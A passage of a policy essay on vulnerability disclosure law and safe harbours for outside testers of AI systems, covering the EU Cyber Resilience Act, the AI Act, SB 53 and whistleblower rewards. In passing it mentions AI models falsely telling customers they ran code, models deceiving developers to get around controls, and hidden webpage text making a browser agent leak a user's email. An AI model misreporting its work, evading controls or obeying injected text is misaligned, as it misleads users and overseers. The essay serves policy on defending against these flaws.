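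The paid reports were therefore only slightly more likely to be critical, although the tested systems differed and the platform's total may include the paid reports. A clearer advantage was that few of the submissions needed filtering out, whereas two-thirds of submissions across the whole platform were invalid. This may be due more to the invitations than to the payments.

The Defense Department has its own disclosure programme, which doesn't pay for reports. By July 2025 it had processed 30,791 actionable reports, and 7,613 researchers had taken part, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center (2025). Governments can apparently get a lot of useful work without paying, which is evidence against premise 3, that payment draws effort a legal right alone would not. But CISA quotes one researcher, a Navy veteran, who enjoyed helping to protect the country, and an AI company can't count on that kind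 of loyalty.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends duties of this kind to private companies. It covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Most of its obligations take effect on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Under the text of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a manufacturer will then have to:

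- adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure
- give an address where people can report vulnerabilities
- fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose
- publish information about each vulnerability once an update is available, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update

The last duty limits bounty secrecy, because the manufacturer will have to tell the public about a flaw after fixing it even if the tester has signed a non-disclosure agreement. If the manufacturer never produces a fix, this duty won't apply, but the manufacturer would then be in breach of its duty to repair.

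The list of duties doesn't require a disclosure policy to contain a safe harbour. A company could publish a contact address, handle every report promptly and still reserve the right to sue the people who send them. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) describes advice from American, Japanese, British and Dutch agencies on running disclosure programmes, but companies don't have to follow it. The American directive does require agencies to promise not to sue.

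One duty under the act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The reports go to national response teams and to ENISA.

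The act's 24-hour deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. An outsider's demonstration, such as Brave's test of Perplexity's Comet browser, would not have triggered it. From December 2027, Article 15 will also let anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA, including testers whom the manufacturer has ignored.

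### Whether AI products fall under the act

Whether the act covers an AI product depends partly on how people access it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the European Commission's 2026 guidance, an app installed on a phone is a product with digital elements, but a web application opened only in a browser isn't, unless it supports such a product.

Comet is a browser that people install, and the act lists browsers among its "important" products. The hidden text that makes an agent leak a user's email (a) should therefore count as a vulnerability that Perplexity has to handle.

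Whether the act covers a chatbot probably depends on how the developer offers it. If it is a phone app, the servers running the model probably count as part of the product, because the app can't work without them and the developer designed their software. If customers can reach the model only through a website, the act probably doesn't apply. A tester who found the same flaw in both versions could therefore invoke the act only for the app, even though fixing the model would help users of both.

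The act also leaves out cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, which could exclude a model that an app maker rents from another company. But a manufacturer that builds someone else's model into its product as a component must report vulnerabilities in the model to whoever maintains it. This duty would have helped the tester who wanted both a recruitment firm and its model's developer to know about a flaw, but only if the flaw had been a security problem.

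Legislators clearly expected the act to cover some AI products, because it sets out how its rules fit with the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. But the act defines a vulnerability the same way Belgium does, so it probably leaves out the same failures: reinforced delusions (c), biased rankings (d), false accounts of work (e) and perhaps accidental deletions (b).

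### What AI laws ask of developers

AI laws cover more kinds of harm, but they mainly require developers to report on themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, even if no attacker was involved. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion and the user ended up in hospital as a result, the developer might have to report it. But if no one had been harmed yet, a tester's evidence that the chatbot was likely to do this would not trigger the duty.

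Article 85 lets anyone, including outsiders, complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the act. The act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so a job applicant with evidence of a biased ranking could complain once the high-risk rules apply to the tool. The authority must consider her complaint in its supervision, but she gets no right to test the tool and no protection for her user account.

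The act also applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work, so it doesn't cover a customer who found one while prompting a model at home.

The most useful protection is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to giving some independent evaluators free access, and to not retaliating against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results.

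This comes close to making both a legal and a technical safe harbour part of a regulatory system. The evaluators must follow rules much like those of an ordinary safe harbour, such as protecting user data and not using their findings as threats. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, but may take longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a large-scale risk.

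But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the tests concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The novelist whose chatbot wrote an extremist recruitment message wouldn't be protected, because the company hadn't selected her. The code also tells signatories to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents, but its promise against retaliation doesn't cover the people who make those reports.

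### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office must also provide a way for members of the public to report such incidents. This public channel is very narrow, because a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

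None of the five test cases clearly qualifies. The model that misreports its work comes closest, because the law covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that falsely tells a customer it ran some code is far below that threshold.

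SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. The law doesn't require updates for outside testers, although slow or missing replies were the biggest deterrent for the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed.

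From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Audits of developers could also help outside testers. An auditor with access to a company's records could take a sample of rejected reports, rerun the tests and count how many rejections were wrong. Nobody outside the company can do this now. It would work only if the audit covered how the company handles outside reports, and an auditor checking compliance with the company's own safety framework might never look at those reports.

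### Rewards from a regulator

A regulator could also pay for reports, so that companies would no longer decide which findings earn a reward. The best-known example is the whistleblower programme that Congress created at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2010. If someone's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

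Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to this kind of reward with others that similar state laws had already covered. They estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the newly exposed group, relative to the others. The estimate relies on imperfect measures, because much fraud is never discovered, but it suggests that offering to pay informants can change how companies behave as well as bring in reports.

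Most AI flaws don't fit this approach well. To prove a violation, a regulator often needs evidence of what a company knew and when, which an employee can provide from internal documents. An outsider with a set of prompts can show what the model does, but usually not whether the company knew. Her evidence may be just as important to users, but it may not show that anyone broke a law, and there is no reward without a penalty to fund it.

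SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would never exceed the SEC's threshold for paying awards. A state that wanted to reward AI testers would have to set a lower threshold or pay them from its budget.

Employees and outsiders also face different risks. An employee may lose her career, and a large award compensates her for that. An outsider is more likely to lose an account. Thousands of other people could also have found the same flaw, so a large award for prompts would attract many duplicate and speculative reports. The SEC already has this problem. In the 2024 fiscal year it received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people.

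Two features of the SEC's programme would carry over better. It accepts original analysis by outsiders as well as inside information, so a tester's statistics could count as evidence. The SEC also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about possible violations. A similar rule for AI would let a bounty hunter report a dangerous flaw to a regulator without publishing it or breaking her contract.

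### Proposals to make safe harbours compulsory

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the researchers behind the 2024 safe harbour proposal, soon asked Congress for legislation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they proposed adding generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would protect research on social media platforms. Congress had limited a Defense Department bounty for AI models to security vulnerabilities, and they drafted a clause to extend it to "unsafe model behaviors". The extended bounty would be a simpler state-paid reward than the SEC's, because the department could pay for a flaw without first proving that anyone had broken the law.

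They argued for compulsion mainly because voluntary promises had stalled. In July 2023, leading AI companies had pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later few had done much. Several companies had told the three researchers they wouldn't change their policies until the government required it. Stanford HAI published a brief in 2025 that likewise urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

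One objection is cost, because if testing is protected, more people will send reports that someone has to read. About five in six of the reports to CISA's platform in 2023 were invalid, even though the people who sent them had some interest in security. A small company could struggle with even a few hundred reports a month. A law could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as SB 53 does for some of its duties, or provide shared triage, as CISA did for agencies. Shared triage would cost public money unless the larger developers paid for it.

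Another objection is that the law would protect malicious users. Klyman and colleagues' better reply is that a safe harbour protects only research that follows strict rules. They also argue that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because a tester's working jailbreak can leak, and some people who want harmful output will say that they are testing.

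Those rules are hard to apply to a lot of people. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts in a year, of which 200 belong to good-faith testers. If 5% of the other users falsely claim to be researchers, the company will receive 4,990 false claims and 200 true ones. A reviewer would have to reject 96% of the claims without rejecting the true ones.

Registering tests in advance, as the 2024 proposal suggested, would make it much easier to tell good-faith testers from malicious users, because few malicious users would give their name and describe their plans to a university or regulator before starting. But registration excludes people who find a flaw by accident and repeat a prompt a few times to confirm it. A law could let them repeat the prompt a limited number of times without registering, provided they reported the result promptly and didn't spread the harmful output.

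Someone would still have to settle disputes about good faith. Courts are neutral but slow, and a tester who gets her account back after two years has lost the project. A regulator could be quicker, though it would need staff who understood model testing. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed flaws could also settle them. The source of its funding would matter, because some bug hunters already distrust mediation by platforms that companies pay. Funding the panel through a fee on all large developers would at least keep any one company from threatening to take its business elsewhere.

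The company would also need to act before the panel ruled, because waiting a week could be dangerous if a user seems to be extracting instructions for a weapon. The law could let the company suspend the account immediately but require it to send the panel the evidence within a few days, and to restore access unless the panel found bad faith. Some malicious users would get their accounts back this way, and some researchers would lose a week's work.
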